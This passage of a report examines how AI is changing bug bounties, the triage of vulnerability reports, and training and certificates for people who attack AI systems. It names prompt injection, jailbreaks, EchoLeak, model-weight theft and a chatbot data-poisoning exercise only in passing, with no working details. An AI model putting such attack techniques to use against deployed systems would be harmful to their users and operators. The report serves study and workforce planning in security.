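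The surge in valid reports extends well beyond curl. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of new CVEs each month doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, which is among the worst kinds of flaw. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software with its models, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

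Both problems seem to be worst for the projects that the most people depend on. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which poor AI-generated contributions hit large projects hardest, and the maintainers of those projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

All this is strong evidence against a shortage of people who can find conventional flaws. People are sending curl more good reports than its maintainers can comfortably handle, even though nobody pays for them. The evidence is much weaker for attacks like EchoLeak, because most of the reports have been about flaws in ordinary source code.

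### Will AI replace bug hunters?

Joseph Thacker, who has hunted bugs for six years, writes in his blog post *The Future of Bug Bounty* that everyone he knows is building hackbots. He predicts that the bots will find most of the bugs within months, and that companies will then run the same bots themselves. He imagines an agent that costs $50 a day and catches 80% of what people find.

At that price the agent would cost about $18,000 a year, roughly four times Google's average reward per flaw after the 2024 increase. If the 80% were right, few companies would pay outsiders for the same flaws. But the 80% is a guess, and it leaves out the staff who would check and fix what the agent found.

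Thacker has less to gain from this forecast than most people in the debate, because he is predicting the end of his own income. But he is thinking of building tools instead of using them, and a toolmaker would benefit if others believed the forecast.

Sprague, the chief executive of HackerOne, told Zorz that AI makes a crowd of human researchers more valuable but reduces the value of routine findings. She thinks AI is good at familiar types of flaw but less reliable when the weakness depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that somebody can abuse. Consistent with this, 68% of the 408 active researchers in HackerOne's 2026 survey said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards.

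Her best argument, made in an opinion piece for Infosecurity Magazine in July 2026, is that companies relying on the same few models will share the same blind spots, which attackers will look for. Running one model a hundred times gives variations on one approach, without the different starting points that a thousand people would bring. But a company could use models from several developers, or have people with different ideas direct them, which is more or less what hunters with AI tools already do.

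Sprague also reports that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, about 26% more than a year earlier, and that the growth sped up in the third quarter. Bug hunting does not seem to be dying out, but total payments can rise while most hunters earn less if a few use AI to find far more flaws than before. Sprague writes that the growth is not evenly shared.

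Sprague's optimism is no surprise, since HackerOne needs customers to keep believing that outside researchers find things machines miss. Despite their difference in tone, she and Thacker both expect easy flaws to stop earning bounties. They disagree about how long AI will be unable to find the harder ones, though Sprague would not say when that might change. Thacker says he has already seen AI handle complex chains of flaws and business logic, though less consistently than people do.

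Moussouris has taken both sides at different times. At the BSides conference in San Francisco, according to The Stack, she called security the "canary in the coal mine" for AI taking human jobs and said automation would threaten security careers unless researchers acted. In her mid-2026 interview with TechFinitive, she said many companies that had laid people off were hiring again because humans were proving cheaper and more accurate.

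She gave no figures for this rehiring. She runs Luta Security, which advises companies and governments on handling flaws, so she benefits if they think the work needs experienced people. Anthropic had asked her to analyse the US government's case for restricting exports of two of its models, but her comments on Project Glasswing were unflattering to the company.

The maintainers have a different interest, mostly in getting their free time back. Stenberg does not think bounties were a mistake, and considers curl's a success because it encouraged people to examine the code. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, told Jackson that every organisation should have a way to receive reports, but that curl should never have had a bounty. Ellis helped establish the bounty business, so it may suit him to blame a poor fit with curl rather than bounties themselves. Jackson's employer, Aikido, sells AI security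 testing and gains if companies lose faith in bounties.

It is still unclear what will happen to people who look for flaws in AI systems in particular. Some of the flaws they look for depend on how a model behaves inside one company's product, and Sprague would presumably count these among the harder cases. But Abdelnabi and colleagues showed after their contest that a model can already write prompt injections in bulk from known techniques. For now, some companies are still willing to pay more. OpenAI raised its bounties in November, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

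### Checking and fixing

If machines find the flaws, someone still has to work out which ones matter and repair them. In a pilot project, GitHub and Microsoft narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report. Each project received about 16 reports on average, few enough for a small team to at least read.

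Moussouris described a similar drop-off in Project Glasswing's early results for open-source software. Of about 23,000 candidate flaws, perhaps 1,500 were valid, and only about 90 had been patched at that point. Her figures still illustrate that many valid flaws can remain unpatched, but they are out of date as a measure of how much AI can find, because the project has since verified far more flaws.

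HackerOne's 2026 data show the same strain at companies with paid staff. The average time to fix a critical flaw fell by 61% in two years, yet the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%. Both can happen because the average usually counts only fixed flaws. If a team receives ten reports a week, fixes eight in five days each and never gets to the other two, its average is five days, but its backlog grows by about a hundred reports a year.

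In a survey of 111 security leaders for the same report, 70% said confirmed flaws were arriving faster than their teams could fix them. Respondents put the average time to validate a critical finding at 30 hours. If that is all working time, one person could check only about one such finding a week. But the 30 hours may include time reports spent waiting in a queue, in which case more staff would help but greater skill might not.

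The shortage is therefore partly of time and partly of skill, and good bug hunters already have much of that skill. Judging whether a report is real requires understanding how an attacker would use the flaw and what they could reach afterwards. Moussouris adds that dismissing minor flaws is dangerous because attackers can combine several into a serious attack. Jackson writes that some hunters are leaving for consultancy and in-house research, where they could presumably still assess reports.

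Fixing a bug takes knowledge of the particular program, which is harder to hire for than the skill to find one. Someone new to curl can show that it mishandles a certain input without knowing which of the many products that use curl would break after a careless fix.

Checking may not stay scarce for long either. Wordfence's staff now use a group of AI agents to get through more than five times as many reports as before. For many conventional flaws, a machine can run the attack to test whether it works. Sprague argues that AI should not certify its own patches because a model's checks tend to confirm its own output, but this supports an independent check, not necessarily a human one. People seem more likely to keep deciding which repairs can wait when a company can't make them all at once, if only because they will be held responsible for the decision.

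AI flaws take longer to check when the attack works only some of the time. Repeating the attack is easy to automate, but somebody has to decide what counts as success. If companies ever receive AI-written reports of prompt injection in the numbers that curl and Wordfence have seen, they will need people who can make that judgment.

### The flaws that beginners learned on

In 2024, huntr's staff advised newcomers to read other people's published reports, pick a project with a web interface, run a scanner, and then study the code wherever something looked odd. A first valid report might bring a CVE, which McInerney said looked "phenomenal" on the résumé of someone trying to get into security. Huntr's members included students and enthusiasts as well as professionals.

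Several parts of that path have since narrowed. In 2025, hackbots were best at finding cross-site scripting flaws, which are often among a web hacker's first finds. Huntr no longer accepts reports on open-source projects, and Google has paused most of its open-source programme. In her opinion piece, Sprague explains that HackerOne now gives priority to researchers with a record of valid reports, so everyone else waits longer. She thinks this is right only if a talented newcomer can rise quickly, and admits that otherwise HackerOne will have "built a faster gate". Cybersecurity employers have also been adding few junior jobs.

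Waiting also makes it harder to learn. A beginner whose report sits unread for two months, or receives a form rejection because it looks AI-generated, gets none of the coaching that entrants got at DEF CON in 2024.

The AI tools that find easy flaws can also explain unfamiliar code to a student at any hour, and some of the people now sending curl good reports may be newcomers who could not have written them two years ago. Jackson makes a similar point, that AI has made good reports easier to produce as well as bad ones. HackerOne could test whether AI is helping newcomers by publishing how many people report their first valid flaw each month. That number could fall even while total payments and valid reports kept rising.

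Huntr's replacement for its open-source programme may suit people who want to learn about AI flaws. According to the Huntr 2.0 FAQ, members now compete to make AI agents do things they should not, on systems that huntr controls, and get immediate feedback. This is closer to what Protect AI promised in 2023, because the old programme was mostly web security. But members no longer have to write detailed reports, choose targets or persuade a sceptical maintainer, all of which a working bug hunter must do.

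Beginners may also have less to read. McInerney's first advice to them was to study the valid reports on huntr's public page, because these showed which attacks worked in practice. Under huntr's *Participation Terms*, contributors now assign the rights in their findings to Palo Alto Networks and agree not to disclose them to any third party, though they may use the findings for non-commercial research and education. Unless the company publishes the winning attacks, later beginners will have to rediscover many of them.

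## Whether courses, certificates and career routes produce capable researchers

Besides bug bounties, people can learn to find AI flaws through free exercises, university, paid courses, study for a certificate or training from an employer. Many of these options are very new. For example, GIAC, a SANS affiliate, says its certificate for a SANS course in attacking AI systems will not go on general sale until February 2027, so nobody can yet know what flaws most of its holders will find.

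A course can make people better at finding flaws, and it can also help them persuade employers that they are already good at it. Both may be worth paying for, but a course that only helps people persuade employers doesn't increase the number of capable researchers.

### Free exercises and university programmes

Free exercises require only time and a computer, but the older capture-the-flag sites mostly teach conventional security. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues asked 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University what they had learned from such sites. Nine named web exploitation and one named adversarial machine learning. Crucible and the new contests on huntr are closer to AI security.

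Universities ask for much more. The US National Security Agency (NSA) recognises cybersecurity programmes that meet its requirements, and in 2025 it added two kinds that involve AI. The slides for NIST's July 2026 webinar, *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI*, list the units each kind requires.

| Required units | Security of AI | AI for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cybersecurity, IT systems and programming | 3 | 3 |
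| Basic AI, machine learning, mathematics, and AI law and ethics | 4 | 4 |
| Specialist core | 6 | 3 |
| Further unit | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

The specialist core of the security of AI programme includes advanced mathematics, deep learning and adversarial learning, so a graduate should be able to follow the attack that extracted a model's final layer. But networking and network defence are core units only in the other programme, so they might struggle with an attack on an MLflow server.

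By July 2026, the NSA had approved ten programmes in using AI for security and only three in securing AI. The scheme is young, and other universities may teach the subject without the NSA's approval. The NSA also bases its approval on what a university teaches, so approval doesn't show what students can do afterwards.

The US government pays for some of this study. The National Science Foundation has turned its cybersecurity scholarships, which students repay by working in government, into scholarships for cybersecurity and AI.

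### Two courses in attacking AI systems

Two professional courses come closest to teaching people to find AI flaws. The table compares SANS's *SEC536* with *AI-300* from OffSec, another company that sells security training.

| | SANS SEC536 | OffSec AI-300 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days with an instructor, or 18 hours alone | 50 to 100 hours |
| Intended students | Security staff with hands-on experience | Experienced security staff |
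| Practice | 15 full labs | Labs that imitate a company's AI systems |
| Main subjects | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, model theft, agents, and the software around models | Language models, groups of agents, document search, and AI infrastructure |
| Exam | A separate certificate with hands-on tasks | 24 hours spent attacking a simulated company and documenting the flaws |

The OffSec course starts at $1,749, but the student's time is probably worth more. If a penetration tester's time is worth $70 an hour, 50 to 100 hours are worth $3,500 to $7,000.

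The SANS syllabus includes exposed MLflow servers, EchoLeak and the theft of model weights through leaked scores, topics similar to three of the four flaws examined earlier. Students should know general web and application security, but they don't need a background in machine learning or even Python. These prerequisites fit the evidence that conventional researchers already have many of the necessary skills.

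Fifteen labs at just over an hour each would fill the 18-hour course and leave no time for teaching. Students can keep the labs and repeat them at home, and much of the learning may happen then.

The syllabus gives measured success rates for jailbreak techniques, but judging by their titles, none of the labs is mainly about measuring how often the student's own attack succeeds or checking whether a fix has lowered that rate.

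Some bootcamps prepare people for these exams. Evolve Security, for example, sells 48 hours of live online teaching for OffSec's. A high pass rate would not show that a bootcamp had taught anyone to find flaws outside the exam.

OffSec argues in *The AI Security Skills Gap* (2026) that multiple-choice exams test recall and that people learn to secure AI through realistic practice. A practical exam in which candidates spend a day breaking into a system is probably better evidence of ability than a multiple-choice one. But the candidates know, as they would in a contest, that someone has planted flaws for them to find, whereas a bug hunter can spend a month on a product without knowing whether it has any.

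OffSec has a commercial interest in this argument and offers no figures on what its students went on to find. It quotes a survey in which 73% of security professionals expected AI to increase the need for specialised skills. They may be right, but the survey does not show which kind of exam or course works best.

### What the knowledge certificates test

Korinchak (2026) compares the other main certificates in *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*. CompTIA, an industry body, launched SecAI+ in February 2026. Its exam covers both securing AI systems and using AI in security work, with up to 60 questions, some of them practical, in 60 minutes. That allows about a minute per question on average, which is too short for work such as following Keras's loading code from one function to the next, as Mevlüt Akçam did.

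ISACA's certificate is for managers responsible for AI risk and policy. Candidates must already hold a general security certificate, either CISM or CISSP. A manager can pass without ever having attacked an AI system, though the exam may well test useful knowledge.

ISC2, which issues the CISSP, began work on an AI security certificate in July 2026. Casey Marks, ISC2's chief operating officer, said in *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* (Dubie, 2026) that security teams knew too little about protecting models from prompt injection and poisoned data. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that ISC2 had already added AI questions to all nine of its existing certificates, but that members and employers kept asking for a separate one.

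The certificate did not yet have a name in late October, according to Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*. The exam covers six areas:

- AI concepts and the basics of security
- governance, ethics, risk and compliance
- data management, privacy and model security
- secure design, engineering and access control
- secure operations and responding to incidents
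- threats, testing and managing systems over their lifetime

Only the last of these areas mentions testing, perhaps because of how ISC2 chose them. About 10,000 professionals took part in surveys about their work, and ISC2 (2026) says it wants the certificate to match what people do in their jobs. Most security professionals don't look for new flaws for a living, so a certificate that matches their work will mostly cover other things.

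Candidates normally need four years of paid experience in cybersecurity or AI, including one year in at least two of the six areas. But a CISSP or one of several other ISC2 certificates can replace the whole requirement, so someone could qualify without having worked on AI.

ISC2 wanted 3,000 volunteers to take a pilot exam in December. Marks said the pilot would provide evidence on whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". A pilot can identify confusing questions and show whether candidates' scores are consistent. ISC2 would also have to follow candidates after the exam to learn whether those with high scores find more flaws.

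Some certificates require no exam. ISC2 (2025) offers one in AI strategy to anyone who completes six online courses totalling 16 hours. A count of certificate holders can therefore include both people who passed a difficult exam and people who only completed online courses.

### What a certificate does for a career

Certificates can help people get interviews, whether or not they show skill. The recruiter David Gadd says in Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers* that companies increasingly use certificates to filter applicants, often with software that searches for the certificate's name.

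Employers seem less convinced that certificates improve security. Immersive Labs surveyed more than 570 senior security leaders, and an article on NIST's website reports that almost all their organisations encouraged certificates but only 32% called them effective against threats. Immersive Labs sells practical exercises that compete with certificates, but Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022) also found many managers who saw no value in a long list of them.

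The career effects of AI certificates have been hard to study for some time. CSET's *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications* looked at earlier certificates in AI generally and found little data on how many people completed them or what jobs they got afterwards.

### Learning on the job

The people who found the best-documented flaws mostly learned by working. Dan McInerney and Ravia, of the EchoLeak team, had both worked in security before they attacked AI systems. They almost certainly couldn't have taken the new courses, so their careers aren't evidence against them.

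A junior post on an AI red team or in a government institute gives newcomers things that are hard to provide in a course, such as real targets and colleagues who can explain why a report is weak. Fellowships, which pay people to do supervised research for a limited time, can provide them too. But places are scarce because supervision takes experienced people's time.

Newcomers also need jobs, but junior security posts have grown much more slowly than senior ones. *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) cites an ISC2 survey in which 56% of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year. A newcomer without four years of paid experience or an existing certificate would also not meet ISC2's requirements.

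The success of people admitted to a programme can overstate how much the programme helped them. Suppose a fellowship chooses 20 people from 500 applicants, and 15 of the 20 find a serious flaw within a year. If the organisers picked the strongest applicants, perhaps 12 of the 15 would have found one anyway, and the fellowship made a difference to only three people.

### A small study of professionals and students

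Kakkad and colleagues tested one kind of teaching directly, though on very few people. They also surveyed 12 professionals, whom they recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through their university's alumni message board. The survey took ten minutes and paid $5.

They report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while people with a background in machine learning were not. They call this an "expertise effect".

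The evidence for this effect is very weak. The study's measure of concern was a question about how relevant security is to machine learning. One of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. All seven chose at least "moderately relevant", but so did four of the other five.

A larger problem is that Kakkad and colleagues seem to have miscalculated their statistics. They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability, called a p-value, of seeing a pattern at least as unlikely as the one observed if people's backgrounds made no difference. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues seem to have calculated the probability of only the exact counts they observed, with some arithmetic slips. The test also requires adding the probability of every other possible set of counts that is no more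 likely.

| Background | Value they report | p-value from the counts in their appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.07 |

None of the corrected p-values is below 0.05, and the results for security and machine learning education are almost the same. The last row is less certain because the appendix labels its counts inconsistently. The survey does not show that security training makes people more alert to attacks on models, though with only 12 people it could have missed a real difference.

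None of the 12 professionals mentioned capture-the-flag exercises as a way of keeping up with threats to machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues therefore built two exercises and paid 15 Carnegie Mellon students $50 each for a one-hour session that included trying them. The students had volunteered as security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and ten specialised in information security, while only two had a background in AI.

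In the easier exercise, students typed sentences into a program that learned from each one. They had to continue until it sorted six test sentences into the right product categories with at least 80% confidence. Twelve of the 15 students succeeded within the 15-minute limit. The exercise may have taught them how a model learns from its users, but it had them improve the model rather than attack it.

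In the harder exercise, students attacked a bakery's chatbot that learned from what customers typed. They had to feed it misleading text until it mistook the best-selling cookie for another product, a simple case of poisoning training data. Nobody solved it, although about half of the students said 15 minutes was the right amount of time.

The students rated their agreement with four statements before and after the exercises. Afterwards, more of them rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning was already high and did not change. They became slightly less enthusiastic about capture-the-flag exercises as a way to learn security.

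Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the exercises effectively interest students in attacks on machine learning. The changes in students' attitudes give this some support, but the study had no comparison group, and the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

However, the students' interest doesn't show that they gained skill. The second exercise came closest to measuring their ability to carry out attacks, and all 15 students failed it. Testing whether they had learned to poison a model would have required one poisoning task before the teaching and a different but equally hard one afterwards.

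Self-reports from longer courses have the same limitation. Kakkad and colleagues cite a course by Nelson and Shoshitaishvili that consisted of security challenges. Most students found it arduous but said they had learned something new. They may well have, but people can sincerely feel they have learned a lot and still be unable to find a security flaw on their own.

### Should security people learn machine learning, or the reverse?

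Course designers have to choose between teaching about models to people who can already break into software and teaching attack techniques to people who already understand models.

For most flaws, it is quicker to teach security staff about AI than to teach machine learning engineers about security, because finding these flaws takes very little machine learning, as huntr's staff pointed out. SANS offers security staff an 18-hour introduction to attacking AI. It recommends taking two general hacking courses first, though it earns more from people who take all three. A machine learning engineer who followed that advice would have far more to study.

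Teaching security to machine learning people makes more sense for attacks on the model itself. The attack that extracted a model's final layer depended on a fact about how language models calculate their answers, and a web security researcher would probably not think of the attack after a short course. People trained in research may also already know how to measure success rates.

Training the people who build models can also prevent flaws. An engineer who knows about poisoning can check the training data before an attacker gets to it. Several professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues recommended it, and the researchers want universities to include security in machine learning courses. Such training could reduce the number of flaws without adding anyone able to find new ones, so a count of capable bug hunters would not reflect its benefits.

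Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviews suggested that knowing how a model works doesn't make someone think like an attacker. A security course would therefore need to change habits as well as teach techniques.

When a team mixes AI and security specialists, not every member has to be taught both fields. One professional in the survey recommended that AI and security teams do "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. Such a team is well suited to an attack like EchoLeak, which took both AI and security skills.

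The drawback of a team is cost. A small company may be able to afford only one tester, and a bug hunter who brings in a partner has to share the reward. Team members also need to know enough about each other's fields to notice what is worth passing on.

If most of the flaws are in the software around models, a limited training budget is probably best spent teaching security people some machine learning and statistics, and bringing in machine learning specialists for the harder attacks on models. The case for this is strongest for open-source software, where the flaws were counted. A company with a hosted assistant may need more people who know how models behave.

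### ISC2's coalition

Employers need to know what job they want done before they can choose sensibly between these kinds of people. ISC2 announced its Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition on 20 October 2026 to help with this. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, told Poireault that a bank and a hospital still describe such jobs very differently.

The coalition wants to bring together employers, human resources managers, security chiefs, standards bodies and governments. It planned to meet for the first time in November. Beale hopes that by spring 2027 some companies will be trying out the coalition's first toolkits for writing job descriptions and for hiring and developing staff. ISC2 expects to make the tools available to everyone eventually. The coalition will not write new standards.

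Clearer job descriptions would help researchers collect the missing figures on pay and vacancies for jobs that involve attacking AI systems, and would help applicants choose a course.

But the toolkits won't teach anyone to find a flaw, and ISC2 has a stake in how employers describe these jobs. Beale expects ISC2's new certificate to help define some of the roles, though not as the only solution. If a toolkit recommends the certificate for a red teaming job, employers may turn away capable attackers who don't have it.

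### A trial that would settle whether training works

The best way to find out whether a course works is to assign places at random. Suppose 400 people who meet the entry requirements apply for a course with 200 places. The organisers draw lots instead of choosing the most impressive applicants, and offer the other 200 a place a year later. On average, the two groups will be equally talented and motivated at the start.

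After a year, the researchers count the people in each group who have reported a valid, previously unreported AI flaw. Reviewers check the reports without knowing which group each person was in. The researchers must count everyone who won a place, including those who dropped out, because people who finish a hard course are likely to be more determined.

The number of people needed depends on how much difference the course makes. The table assumes that 10% of people who don't take the course would find a flaw within the year, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

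| Share who find a flaw after the course | People needed in both groups together |
|---|---|
| 30% | About 125 |
| 20% | About 400 |
| 15% | About 1,370 |

A trial with 400 applicants would be large enough if the course doubled people's chances. At OffSec's lowest price, 200 places would cost about $350,000. A provider with more applicants than places could run the trial for much less, because it would be teaching 200 people anyway.

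A third group would make the result easier to interpret. The organisers could pay its members to hunt for AI flaws, without any teaching, for as many hours as the students spend on the course. If they did as well as the students, the benefit would come from practice, and a training budget might be better spent on paying beginners to hunt for flaws.

AI tools complicate the count of reported flaws, because a participant with a good AI agent might report ten without understanding any of them. Every group should have access to the same tools, and everyone should also take a supervised test at the start and end of the year, on products that contain both planted flaws and harmless oddities. The test would show who can tell a real flaw from a false one, and it would include people who took jobs inside companies and can't publish what they find.

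The researchers could also recruit people from both security and machine learning, and randomly assign participants within each group, to begin to learn which group gains more from the same course. A clear answer would require many more than 400 participants.

ISC2 could, more cheaply, follow the later work of volunteers for its pilot exam, with their permission, and check whether those with higher scores found more flaws. This would not show that studying for the exam had helped them, since talented people may do well at both. But if scores were unrelated to finding flaws, employers who want bug hunters would have little reason to ask for the certificate.
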